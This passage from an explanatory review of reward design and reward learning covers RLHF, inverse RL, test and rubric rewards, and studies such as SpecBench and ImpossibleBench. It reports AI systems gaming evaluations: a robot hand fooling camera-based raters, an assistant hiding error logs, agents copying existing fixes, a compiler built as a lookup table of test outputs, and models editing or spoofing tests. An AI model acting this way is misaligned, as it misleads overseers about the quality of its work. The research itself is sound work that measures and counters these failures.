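One participant chose −1 for hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only, and 1 for neither. These values rank the conditions sensibly, but the policy that earns the most reward is to stay at the water and drink forever. An agent that does this earns 0.3 on most steps. If it sets out for the food, it may become thirsty on the way and then lose 1 on every step until it gets back to the water. Most participants rated each condition separately like this. Only 30% remarked that an agent adds up its rewards over time, and Booth and colleagues identify overlooking this as the main cause of the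 invalid rewards.

They also found that people fit rewards to one learning algorithm. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better than their submission with at least one standard algorithm. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained agents on 5,196 reward functions and ranked them by performance on the real task. Changing only the discount rate produced nearly unrelated rankings, with correlations between 0.04 and 0.12. Good results with one setup are therefore weak evidence that a reward is good in general.

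The study used one toy task, and each participant had an hour. A professional would have more time, but a real task would require choosing far more than four numbers. Booth and colleagues say the results support inverse reward design, which treats a written reward as evidence of what its designer wanted rather than as the definition of the task.

### Eight checks on driving rewards

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examines the reward functions in 19 papers on self-driving cars and proposes eight checks for designers. A reward function that fails any of the first four has a problem, while failing any of the others is a warning.

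| Check | What a designer should look for |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Rewards for a style of behaviour, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same |
| Preference order | Two outcomes that people rank one way and the reward ranks the other way |
| Risk tolerance | A willingness to gamble that people would not accept |
| Loopholes | Bad behaviour by trained agents that earns extra reward |
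| Missing attributes | Outcomes that matter but do not affect the reward |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms that measure the same outcome |
| Trial and error | Changes to the reward whose purpose is to improve the agent's results |
| Incomplete description | No statement of the full reward, discount rate, time step or conditions for ending an episode |

At least 13 of the 19 papers used shaping, such as rewards for staying near the centre of the lane or penalties for changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Knox and colleagues studied ten of the papers in detail and found that eight used shaping, but none of the eight separated it from the real objective or discussed whether it was safe.

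One test of preference order compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Nine of the ten reward functions allowed the comparison, and seven of those nine gave crashing a higher return than staying parked.

The check on risk tolerance applies the continuity axiom to a gamble between arriving and crashing, with staying parked as the outcome in between. Knox and colleagues solve

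G(parked) = p × G(arrives) + (1 − p) × G(crashes),

where G is the return and p is the probability of arriving. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car earns 10 points per kilometre on a 10 km trip and loses 150 for a crash. Arriving earns 100, crashing halfway earns 50 − 150 = −100, and staying parked earns 0. The solution is p = 0.5, which means one crash for every successful trip, or one every 15 km. Any car that crashes less often than this scores better than a parked one. To require 100,000 km between crashes, the designer would have to raise the penalty to about a million points.

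Even the strictest of the nine published reward functions would permit 2,000 times as many crashes as Knox and colleagues roughly estimated for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. One of the nine was for a racing game, where this standard doesn't apply.

Designers have a reason to choose low penalties, because an agent that drives badly at first may learn from a large penalty never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves, or starting from a policy that can already drive.

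Eight of the papers described how their rewards were designed, and all eight used trial and error. This process probably removes the most obvious loopholes, since designers notice them and change the reward. It is much less likely to expose a reward that weighs the risk of rare crashes wrongly. The checks are also hard to apply thoroughly. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other general method for validating driving rewards, and judged it impractical to search by hand for every behaviour that a driving reward might wrongly encourage.

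### Reward functions written by language models

A language model can take over much of the trial and error. *Eureka* (2023) describes the loop that many later systems build on. An engineer provides a task description, the environment's code and a *fitness function*, a program that scores trained agents. The language model writes several reward functions, and a learning algorithm trains an agent on each. The fitness function scores the agents, and the best reward function goes back into the prompt with its score and comments on the results. The language model then writes a new batch.

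Using the language model GPT-4, this method designed rewards that matched those of human experts in 83% of 29 environments, according to the summary in *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026). The tasks included spinning a pen with a robotic hand.

Eureka keeps whichever reward scores best on the fitness function. If that function measured only the height of the Lego brick's bottom face, the search would favour rewards that teach flipping the brick. Eureka helps when success is easy to recognize but hard to learn from, because the fitness function only has to score the finished behaviour and the language model can supply the shaping. It doesn't help with criteria the engineer left out of the fitness function. Ma and colleagues also point out that writing a fitness function isn't necessarily easier than writing the reward.

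Several later systems improve the search. *RF-Agent* (2026) explores reward functions as branches of a tree, but it still has to train agents repeatedly. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) splits a task into simpler subtasks. *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (2025) trains the model that writes the rewards, using the resulting agents' performance as that model's reward, so the choice of performance measure matters even more. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) has language models derive the measure from a description of the task, so the result depends on how well they interpret that description.

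Ma and colleagues tried to do without a fitness function in Gran Turismo 7. Their instruction was to win races while obeying the rules of motorsport and showing good sportsmanship. In each of four rounds, a language model wrote ten reward functions and the researchers trained agents on five. A second model compared the agents in pairs, using video and driving data, and a person commented on the winner. The second model agreed with human judges 74% of the time, while the humans agreed with each other 79% of the time.

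The researchers ran the process ten times. They used GT Sophy, a superhuman agent with a reward designed by experts, to set limits on time spent off the track and in contact with other cars, and disqualified any final agent that exceeded either limit. All ten agents passed, and three had a better average finishing place than GT Sophy. When a language model wrote the comments instead of a person, only three of the ten passed, though one of those also beat GT Sophy. Without human comments, the system could still produce fast drivers, but it usually failed to make them follow the rules, the harder part of the instruction to measure.

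*ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *behavioral gap* for the mismatch between what a user intends and what the trained agent does. For instance, a four-legged robot told to trot may drag itself forward with its front legs and still earn a high reward for speed. The paper's system, also called ROOT, has a model watch videos of each trained agent and describe what is wrong, and it keeps a record of every earlier attempt.

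A comparison of ROOT with five earlier methods on seven movement tasks used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write the rewards in every case. Eureka's agent scored 80% on a measure of trotting but only 1% on cantering and 2% on crawling sideways like a crab. ROOT's agents scored 87%, 71% and 48% on the same three gaits.

These results show progress, but the study's measures of success often conflict. On the crab crawl, an agent trained with the earlier method Text2Reward scored 65% for moving its legs in the right pattern, compared with 48% for ROOT's agent. Yet a panel of video models rated ROOT's agent much higher, and human judges also favoured ROOT over the other methods as a group. The video models were also unreliable. They gave one agent 3.94 out of 5 for trotting, though it scored 0% on the measure of trotting.

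The human judgements are the closest of the three to what a user wants, and the judges preferred ROOT in only 51% to 63% of comparisons on the three behaviours tested. This is modest evidence that newer systems capture intentions better, and it is much weaker than the evidence that they score better on a chosen measure. The gains in both studies also depended on someone or something judging the agents' behaviour. Ma and colleagues add that users' instructions are often imperfect, and that users refine their idea of good behaviour by watching the agents.

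## Learning the reward function from human feedback

If people have to judge an agent's behaviour anyway, an engineer can train a reward function on their judgements instead of writing one. Krakovna and colleagues point out that evaluating an outcome is often easier than specifying it. For example, a person can recognize a good backflip without being able to define one in terms of joint angles and speeds.

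OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) compares a reward function learned from human feedback with a handwritten one. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 human judgements, which took less than an hour to make. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for backflips, which multiplied the robot's backward rotation by a formula involving its height and speed. The robot trained on the handwritten function also did backflips, but much less elegantly.

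### From comparisons to a reward

The backflip experiment used a method that Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, developed for simulated robots and Atari games. The reward comes from a neural network called the *reward model*, and three processes run at the same time:

1. The agent acts, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains its policy on the reward model's output.
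2. The system picks pairs of video clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and shows them to a person. The person chooses the better clip, calls them equally good, or says that they can't be compared, in which case the system discards the pair.
3. The system retrains the reward model to fit all the comparisons so far.

To fit the reward model, the researchers need a rule that connects rewards to choices. They use the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952 and resembles the rating system for chess players. If R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards that the model assigns to the two clips, the predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1 is

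P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

Suppose the totals are 2 for clip 1 and 1 for clip 2. The model predicts that the person will pick clip 1 with probability 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. If the person picks clip 1, the loss is 0.31 and training widens the gap between the totals slightly. If the person picks clip 2, the loss is 1.31 and training narrows the gap, with an adjustment nearly three times as large.

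The prediction depends only on the difference between the totals, so totals of 102 and 101 give the same prediction as totals of 2 and 1. The researchers therefore rescale the rewards to have an average of zero and a fixed spread.

They also allow for mistakes by assuming that the person answers at random 10% of the time. Without this assumption, a model that scored two clips 10 apart would give the lower-scored clip a probability of about 0.00005 of being preferred, and one careless answer would produce a loss of 10. With the assumption, the probability never falls below 0.05 and the loss never exceeds 3.

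On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained on about 700 human comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. In the driving game Enduro, human feedback worked better than the game's own score, because the human judges favoured any progress towards passing other cars. In Q*bert, the agent never learned to beat the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

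The timing of the feedback also mattered. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to very long rallies. The reward model had learned only part of the true reward from the early clips, and the agent moved on to behaviour that those clips didn't cover. The remedy is to keep collecting comparisons as the agent changes, but this corrects only the errors that a person can see in the clips. Strong optimization can still bring out errors in parts of the reward model that few comparisons have tested.

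### Learning from demonstrations

A person's behaviour while doing the task is another source of evidence. *Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward function that would explain that behaviour. This requires a *behavioural model*, an assumption about how people's actions depend on their rewards.

The simplest assumption is that people always act optimally, but then a single mistake by the demonstrator would rule out the correct reward. A common alternative is the *Boltzmann-rational* model, in which the person is noisily rational and chooses action a in state s with probability proportional to

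exp(β Q(s, a)).

Here Q(s, a) is the highest expected return the person can get after taking action a in state s, and β measures how reliably they pick better actions. If they choose between two actions with Q-values of 5 and 4, they take the better one 73% of the time at β = 1, more than 99% of the time at β = 5, and half the time at β = 0. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with actions in place of clips. The algorithm searches for rewards that make the observed actions likely.

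According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), inverse reinforcement learning has become important in many areas of robotics, including predicting trajectories for self-driving vehicles. An inferred reward that produces the right behaviour is good enough for prediction or imitation, even if it doesn't match what the person wants. But it has to match if an agent will pursue it in situations the person never demonstrated.

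### Many rewards fit the same data

People can do the same thing for different reasons, so even unlimited demonstrations may not identify a single reward function. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows exactly which reward functions are consistent with each of several kinds of data.

Two changes to the reward do not affect the behaviour of a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator. One is potential-based shaping. The other is moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing their average. For example, if an action leads to X or Y with equal probability, the demonstrator behaves the same whether each outcome has a reward of 1 or X has 10 and Y has −8, because the average is 1 in both cases.

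Comparisons can leave less ambiguity, and noisy comparisons are more informative than perfect ones. A person who follows the Bradley–Terry formula chooses a slightly better clip a little more than half the time and a much better one nearly always, so the frequencies show the size of each difference. A person who never makes a mistake reveals only the order. If the order is A, B, C, it doesn't show whether B is better than an even gamble between A and C. The advantage of noisy comparisons depends on having unlimited data and on people's mistakes following the formula exactly.

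The ambiguity is mostly harmless if the agent works in the environment where the data came from, because the remaining rewards usually have the same best policies. It can be serious in other environments. For example, if the action above always leads to Y in the new environment, one candidate reward gives 1 and the other gives −8. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the reward can depend on an action's outcome as well as on the state and the action, the data are compatible with any expected reward wherever the new environment's probabilities differ from the old ones.

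One suggestion is to combine kinds of data that leave different ambiguities about the reward, or to collect data in several environments. Varying the environment looks more promising, because most kinds of data leave similar ambiguities when they all come from one environment. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how to infer rewards that carry over to new environments. Extra knowledge about the reward can also help. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2026 result that the reward is fully determined if the researcher knows some policy whose expected reward is zero in every state. But the researcher would have to know this about a reward that has not been written down.

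### A wrong model of the person

The results on ambiguity assume that the behavioural model is correct, but it is never exactly correct. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) analyses how far a person's behaviour can depart from each standard model before the inferred reward is wrong.

Inference that assumes perfect optimality is not robust to any departure from it. The Boltzmann-rational model is more robust. If the person has some chance of taking every action but is most likely to take the best ones, the inferred reward will still have the right optimal policies. However, it will rank all policies correctly only if the model's only error is a wrong value of β. A wrong β just rescales the inferred reward, because doubling β has the same effect on behaviour as doubling every reward.

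An error in the discount rate is much worse. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that however small this error is, the inferred reward can be almost unrelated to the true one. The same is true of errors in the assumed probabilities of the environment. In 2022, Skalse and Abate had presumed that a nearly correct discount rate would give a nearly correct reward.

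Potential-based shaping helps explain why. Suppose the person's discount rate is 0.94 but the algorithm assumes 0.95. Under the assumed rate, adding 0.95Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to a reward changes no behaviour, so the data cannot rule out a reward that contains this term. At the person's real rate, the term would cancel only if it were 0.94Φ(s′) − Φ(s), so the extra 0.01Φ(s′) is a real bonus for reaching state s′. If Φ(s′) is 1,000, the bonus is 10 points, and the data don't limit how large Φ can be.

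An algorithm that considers only a restricted set of rewards might avoid this worst case, but only if the set includes the true reward, which is hard to ensure. The problem is realistic in one respect, because estimates of how people discount the future vary widely.

The obvious remedy is to model the person better. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reviews several attempts, including models of people who dislike risk and of people who discount hyperbolically, meaning that they put unusual weight on immediate rewards. In experiments, Lawrence Chan and colleagues found that wrong models can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrink as the models improve. So better models are worth having, even though none will be exact.

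Another option is to learn the behavioural model from data along with the reward. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that a preference for simple explanations isn't enough to make this work. A person who pursues a reward perfectly behaves exactly like one who pursues the opposite reward and always makes the worst possible choice. To tell the two apart, the algorithm needs an assumption about people that doesn't come from their behaviour.

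Recent work relaxes some assumptions about how people behave. Most earlier models treat a person's behaviour as fixed, whereas *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) infers the preferences of someone who is still learning the task. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* allows for a demonstrator who is slightly mistaken about the task or noisier than expected. In its analysis, the demonstrator's loss from a wrong noise level grows at most with the square of the error. Faster algorithms still depend on a correct behavioural model. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that when the model is wrong, the method still returns a well-defined reward, but not necessarily the person's own.

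### Treating a written reward as evidence

A designer's attempt to write a reward function is also human behaviour that an agent can learn from. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that an agent treat the written reward as evidence about the intended reward and interpret it in the context of the environments the designer had in mind.

In their example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to stay on dirt paths rather than grass. She tests her reward function in environments with only dirt, grass and targets. The robot later encounters lava, which she never thought to penalize. A robot that takes the reward literally will drive through the lava if that is the shortest route.

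Rewards in this method are weighted sums of features, such as the number of steps on each type of terrain. Let w′ be the weights that the designer wrote, and let φ′ be the average features of the behaviour that those weights produce in her test environment. For any candidate w for the intended weights, the product w·φ′ measures how good that behaviour really is. The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environments they consider. Bayes' rule then gives the *posterior*, the probability of each candidate after seeing the written reward:

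P(w | w′) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ′) / Z(w).

P(w) is the candidate's prior probability, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Z(w) is the sum of exp(β w·φ) over every reward the designer could have written, where φ is the behaviour each would have produced. Dividing by Z(w) means a candidate gets no credit for giving high rewards to every behaviour.

The test environment contains no lava, so the lava feature is zero in φ′ and in every φ. The lava weight is therefore multiplied by zero and has no effect on the formula. If lava weights of −10, 0 and +10 were equally likely beforehand, they still are afterwards, even though the designer's reward gives lava a weight of 0.

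This uncertainty alone does not make the robot cautious. Suppose each step reduces the reward by 1, and the robot can take 4 steps across one lava cell or 8 steps around it. The average lava weight is 0, so the expected rewards are −4 and −8, and a robot that maximizes expected reward crosses the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot plan for the worst plausible weights. The reward for the lava route is then −14, so the robot goes around. The robot becomes cautious around anything the designer's tests did not cover, because the candidate rewards differ most there.

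In simulations, a robot using this method avoided lava far more reliably than one that took the reward literally. The method also helped when two sensors agreed during testing but later one registered lava as a target and the other registered it as grass. The robot went to a target that both sensors recognized. In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector and saw each cell only as 50 numbers. It still avoided lava when the designer's reward used those numbers directly. It did worse when a classifier first sorted each cell into a known terrain, because the designer's reward was then not a weighted sum of the 50 numbers, which made the intended reward harder to infer.

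The main drawback is that the robot avoids good surprises, such as an unexpected pot of gold, as well as bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the robot should ask the designer about cases where it is uncertain, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) develops this approach. Asking takes the designer's time, and it helps only if one of the candidate rewards is close to the intended one. The original method is limited to rewards that are weighted sums of features, and computing the posterior requires solving many planning problems, which is slow in complex environments.

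Evidence for inverse reward design's assumption about designers is also mixed. Many of the rewards in the Hungry Thirsty study worked only in the easy layouts, which roughly fits the assumption. However, many participants made the same mistake, and the method's simple model of random errors does not account for shared mistakes.

### Evaluators who see only part of the outcome

So far, the evaluator could see what the agent did. In one of OpenAI's experiments, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hover between the object and the camera. On video it appeared to be holding the object, so the evaluators approved. The researchers fixed this for that task by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge, but they had to notice the trick first.

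*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses this kind of failure in general. Companies have used reinforcement learning from human feedback, as the approach is now called, to train language models such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. When such a model browses the web or runs software, users often see only its final answer or a log. An evaluator has to guess what happened and judges the behaviour by the return they expect given that guess. Training therefore favours the behaviour that looks best to the evaluator.

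One of their examples is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. To see how the incentive arises, suppose a successful installation is worth 6, a failure with a visible error is worth −5, a failure with a hidden error is worth −7, and not trying is worth 0 (these numbers are invented). Installation succeeds half the time. Leaving errors visible is then worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 5 = 0.5 on average, and hiding them is worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 7 = −0.5.

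If the log shows neither success nor failure, the evaluator doesn't know whether the assistant hid an error or never tried. An evaluator who thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden error values the empty log at 0.2 × (−7) = −1.4. Hiding errors then appears to be worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 1.4 = 2.3, so training will favour it. Leaving errors visible looks better only if the evaluator puts the chance of a hidden error above about 71%.

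Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, in which the agent scores better by making evaluators overestimate its performance more than they otherwise would. The opposite problem is *overjustification*, in which the agent sacrifices real performance to stop evaluators from underestimating it. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting with a supervisor describing last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. Similarly, an assistant might print a long, unwanted log to prove that it did the work.

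They prove that if the policy that looks best to the evaluator is not optimal, and the optimal policy does not look best, then the first policy must show at least one of these two problems compared with the second. The proof assumes that each state always produces the same observation. The result also applies to direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It holds even if the agent does not influence the evaluator's preferences, though such influence is a further danger.

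To fix this, they propose including the evaluator's beliefs in the formula that connects rewards to choices. They tested this in four simulated settings where ordinary training failed to find the best policy, and it succeeded in three. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the evaluator's choices in that setting did not fully determine the reward. For example, if a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors, the choices determine only an average value for the two cases. A reward that strongly favours the hidden version can then fit the choices perfectly, so even a correct model of the evaluator may not be enough.

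When the choices do determine the returns, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred returns. This is more encouraging than the results on discount rates. But someone still has to specify those beliefs, and people don't form beliefs about every detail of a complex system. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) therefore looks for models broad enough to include the evaluator's true beliefs without describing them exactly, though this work is still theoretical.

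Lang and colleagues also mention two ways to give evaluators more information. Developers could combine many easily collected judgements based on partial views with a few harder-to-collect ones based on everything that happened. Or evaluators could question the AI system about what they cannot see, which would require a reliable way to find out what the system has represented internally and translate it into terms people understand.

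## Tests, rubrics and written instructions as rewards for language models

Human judgements are slow to collect, and evaluators can miss what a model did. Developers therefore also train language models on rewards that a computer can calculate without a person. For mathematics and code, a program usually checks the result. For medical advice, essays and other work with no single right answer, another language model often grades the response against written criteria.

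### Checkable answers and tests

A *verifiable reward* comes from a fixed procedure for checking an answer. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), the two usual procedures are comparing a final answer with a known one and running unit tests. A unit test runs code on a chosen input and checks the output.

The reward is often all or nothing. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), where coding agents keep building on their own earlier code, most steps earn 1 if the code passes every check and 0 otherwise. Most steps also re-test earlier features, so an agent generally can't pass if it breaks its old work. When the task is to make code faster, the reward is c × v, where c is 1 if the outputs are correct and v is 1 if the speedup exceeds a threshold, so fast code with wrong outputs earns 0.

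Tests score a program's behaviour only on the inputs that somebody chose. Suppose a developer asks for a function that recognizes leap years and writes three tests: 2024 is a leap year, 2023 isn't, and 2000 is. Here are two wrong programs:

- Program A answers "yes" for every multiple of 4.
- Program B answers "yes" for 2024 and 2000 and "no" for every other year.

Programs A and B both pass all three tests and earn the same reward as a correct program, so training reinforces them just as strongly. If the developer adds a test that 1900 is not a leap year, program A fails, but program B still passes even though it is only a list of answers.

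### Where the tests come from

Training a coding agent takes a very large number of tasks, so developers often reuse tests that programmers wrote for other purposes. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes how the team does this at Alibaba. They start from a pull request (a proposed change to a software project) that fixes a reported issue. They separate the fix from the tests that came with it, restore the code to its earlier state and ask an agent to solve the issue. The tests must fail on the old code and pass with the original fix.

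This check doesn't establish that the tests match the description the agent receives. One description was only the words "do-while loop", but the tests also required an unrelated operator. Another described code to delete a dataset, and its tests required an output message containing the original programmer's typo. An agent could follow either description and still get a reward of 0.

The team built a language model judge to filter out such tasks. Tasks that their agent never solved were much more likely to be faulty, so repeated failure doesn't always mean a task is hard.

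Agents can also pass by looking up the answer. In about 4% of training attempts, a Qwen model retrieved an existing solution, for example by downloading the original fix. Those attempts passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall. The team then added a monitor that checks each attempt's commands, files and network use, and penalizes suspicious shortcuts. On average across three benchmarks, the results were:

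| Share of attempts | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, no shortcut flagged | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed, shortcut flagged | 28.57% | 0.56% |

The ordinary pass rate, which is the sum of the two rows, fell from about 69% to 61%. A developer who looked only at the tests would have preferred the model that cheated more. However, the monitor used in training also produced these figures, so any shortcut it missed counts as a clean pass.

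The Qwen Team want a reward to be easy to produce at scale, faithful to the user's intention, and hard for a stronger model to exploit. They argue that tests are easy to produce and fairly hard to exploit but cover little of that intention. Language model judges cover more of it but are easier to exploit, and human experts are too slow.

### Passing the tests without meeting the specification

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured how much visible tests overstate the quality of a program. Their 30 tasks range from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agent receives a written specification and a set of visible tests, most of which check one feature at a time. Hidden tests then combine those features without adding any requirements. The measure is

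gap = (share of visible tests passed) − (share of hidden tests passed).

In one task, an agent had to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the output in a 2,900-line table. The resulting program looked up each test program in the table and returned the stored output, so it passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the run, the agent had written a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure kept the table-based version because it scored higher on the visible tests.

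A more common failure was a program whose parts didn't work together. One database handled joining, grouping and filtering separately and passed every visible test, but it passed only 35% of the hidden tests because it couldn't group by a column that came from a join.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but found that deliberate exploits were rare. Both the table and the database are specification gaming, since each scored well without meeting the specification. But the agent that built the database could have tried to meet the specification and failed, so the gap is a better measure of how misleading the tests are than of how much agents cheat.

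The largest gaps tended to occur on the largest tasks. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size, although size accounted for only about a fifth of the variation. Adding visible tests that combined features cut the gap on the database task from 35 points to 9, but the gap on the C compiler task grew by 25 points.

Human supervision doesn't remove the problem either. Claude's C Compiler is a 186,000-line program that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under continuous human supervision. It passes a standard suite of more than 900 test programs but only 83.3% of SpecBench's hidden tests. Most of its failures came from accepting invalid programs, such as one that gives three arguments to a function that takes two. The standard suite doesn't catch these failures because it only tests whether valid programs run correctly.

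### Tests that contradict the task

When a program passes faulty tests, it is often unclear whether the model misunderstood the task or ignored it. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removed some of this uncertainty by changing tests so that no correct program could pass. One task was to count the numbers in a range that are divisible by k and have as many even digits as odd ones. Between 10 and 20, with k = 3, the answer is 2 (12 and 18), but the altered test expected 3. A second version of each task kept the original test and added one that contradicted it.

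The models were instructed to follow the description, to stop and explain if a test was wrong, and not to modify the tests. A pass therefore meant that the model had violated the description or changed the tests. When one test was altered, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of tasks based on real software projects, but only 2.9% of self-contained programming problems.

Some models edited the tests, which is reward tampering. Others left the tests alone and wrote code to fit them. GPT-5 once created an object that counted as equal to any text, so that it could match two different expected values.

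The wording of the instructions made a large difference. On the self-contained problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5's pass rate fell from 92% under a looser prompt to 1% under the strictest. The loosest prompt told the model to follow the description and pass all the tests. Doing both was impossible, so a pass under that prompt is weak evidence of cheating. But GPT-5 also passed more than 85% of the time when the prompt asked only for a function that followed the description.

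Letting models end a task by flagging it for a person also helped. GPT-5's cheating rate on the software projects with contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9%. The effect was much smaller for Claude Opus 4.1.

### Rubrics scored by another model

For work that no program can check, a developer can use a *rubric*, a list of criteria for a particular prompt. A judge, usually a language model, decides whether the response meets each criterion. If sᵢ is 1 when the response meets criterion i and 0 otherwise, and wᵢ is that criterion's weight, the usual reward is

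R = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₘsₘ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₘ).

This version is for rubrics that contain only desirable criteria. Experts write some rubrics and language models write others. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains a model to write them, mainly by rewarding it for rubrics that rank a report people preferred above one they rejected.

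Adding up points loses the difference between essential and optional criteria. Suppose a parent writes "My baby has a fever", and the rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, one of which is to state clearly when the baby needs emergency care. An answer that omits this but meets eight other criteria scores 0.8, higher than the 0.5 for an answer that includes it and meets four others.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found this problem in practice. Training a small model on medical rubrics raised its score on criteria like those used in training from 26.6 to 32.1. On separate criteria written by doctors, which tested whether the answer made the right decision for the user, its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model answered the message about the baby with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria. Length alone didn't explain the decline, because cutting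 the answers by 42% left the score on the doctors' criteria unchanged.

The paper's remedy is to group related criteria and give credit for a group only if the response meets all of them. Each group also has a condition that cancels its credit, such as delaying urgent care. This raised the score on the doctors' criteria to 36.8, better than ordinary rubric training but still well below the untrained model. A language model, rather than doctors, applied the criteria in all these tests.

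A rubric can also fail because the judge applies it badly. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared the judges used in training with a panel of three stronger models, looking at criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit. During training on medical questions, the share of these criteria that all three panel models rejected rose from 39% to 65% with a weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a stronger judge. A typical mistake was crediting a two-part criterion when the response met only one part.

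Better judging didn't solve the whole problem. Strong models that compared answers without a rubric still preferred the original model's answers to those of the model trained with the stronger judge. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Even a judge that applies a rubric perfectly can't enforce criteria the rubric omits. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tries to make a fixed rubric harder to exploit by ignoring a random selection of its criteria at each training step.

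A judge's reliability also depends on what it can observe. The Qwen Team found that when judges scored web pages from code and screenshots, models learned to write longer code to raise their scores. This didn't happen when the judge saw recordings of the page in use, with buttons clicked and forms filled in.

### Written principles and the goblins

A developer can instead write a constitution, a document of general principles for a model's behaviour. *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling* (2026) notes that researchers have used constitutions to reward work with no checkable answer. One constitution can cover many tasks, so the developer doesn't need to write criteria for each. But the grader must interpret words like "playful" in each case, so its preferences become part of the reward.

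OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how a reward for a general style went wrong. ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which had written instructions to be a playful and wise mentor. OpenAI trained its models with a reward meant to encourage this personality. After it released GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%.

The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in all other conversations. OpenAI then compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that contained neither. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to be higher for the outputs containing either word.

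OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions. OpenAI says this happened because training doesn't confine a learned habit to the setting where it was rewarded. The company had also used its models' outputs as examples for further training, and many examples in GPT-5.5's training data mentioned goblins or gremlins.

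OpenAI withdrew the personality, removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so OpenAI also added a written instruction to its coding tool, Codex. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, the instruction was never to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". The habit was harmless, and it was easy to spot because "goblin" is a rare word. The same process could spread a habit that is much harder to notice, such as flattery.

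### Cheating or an unclear task

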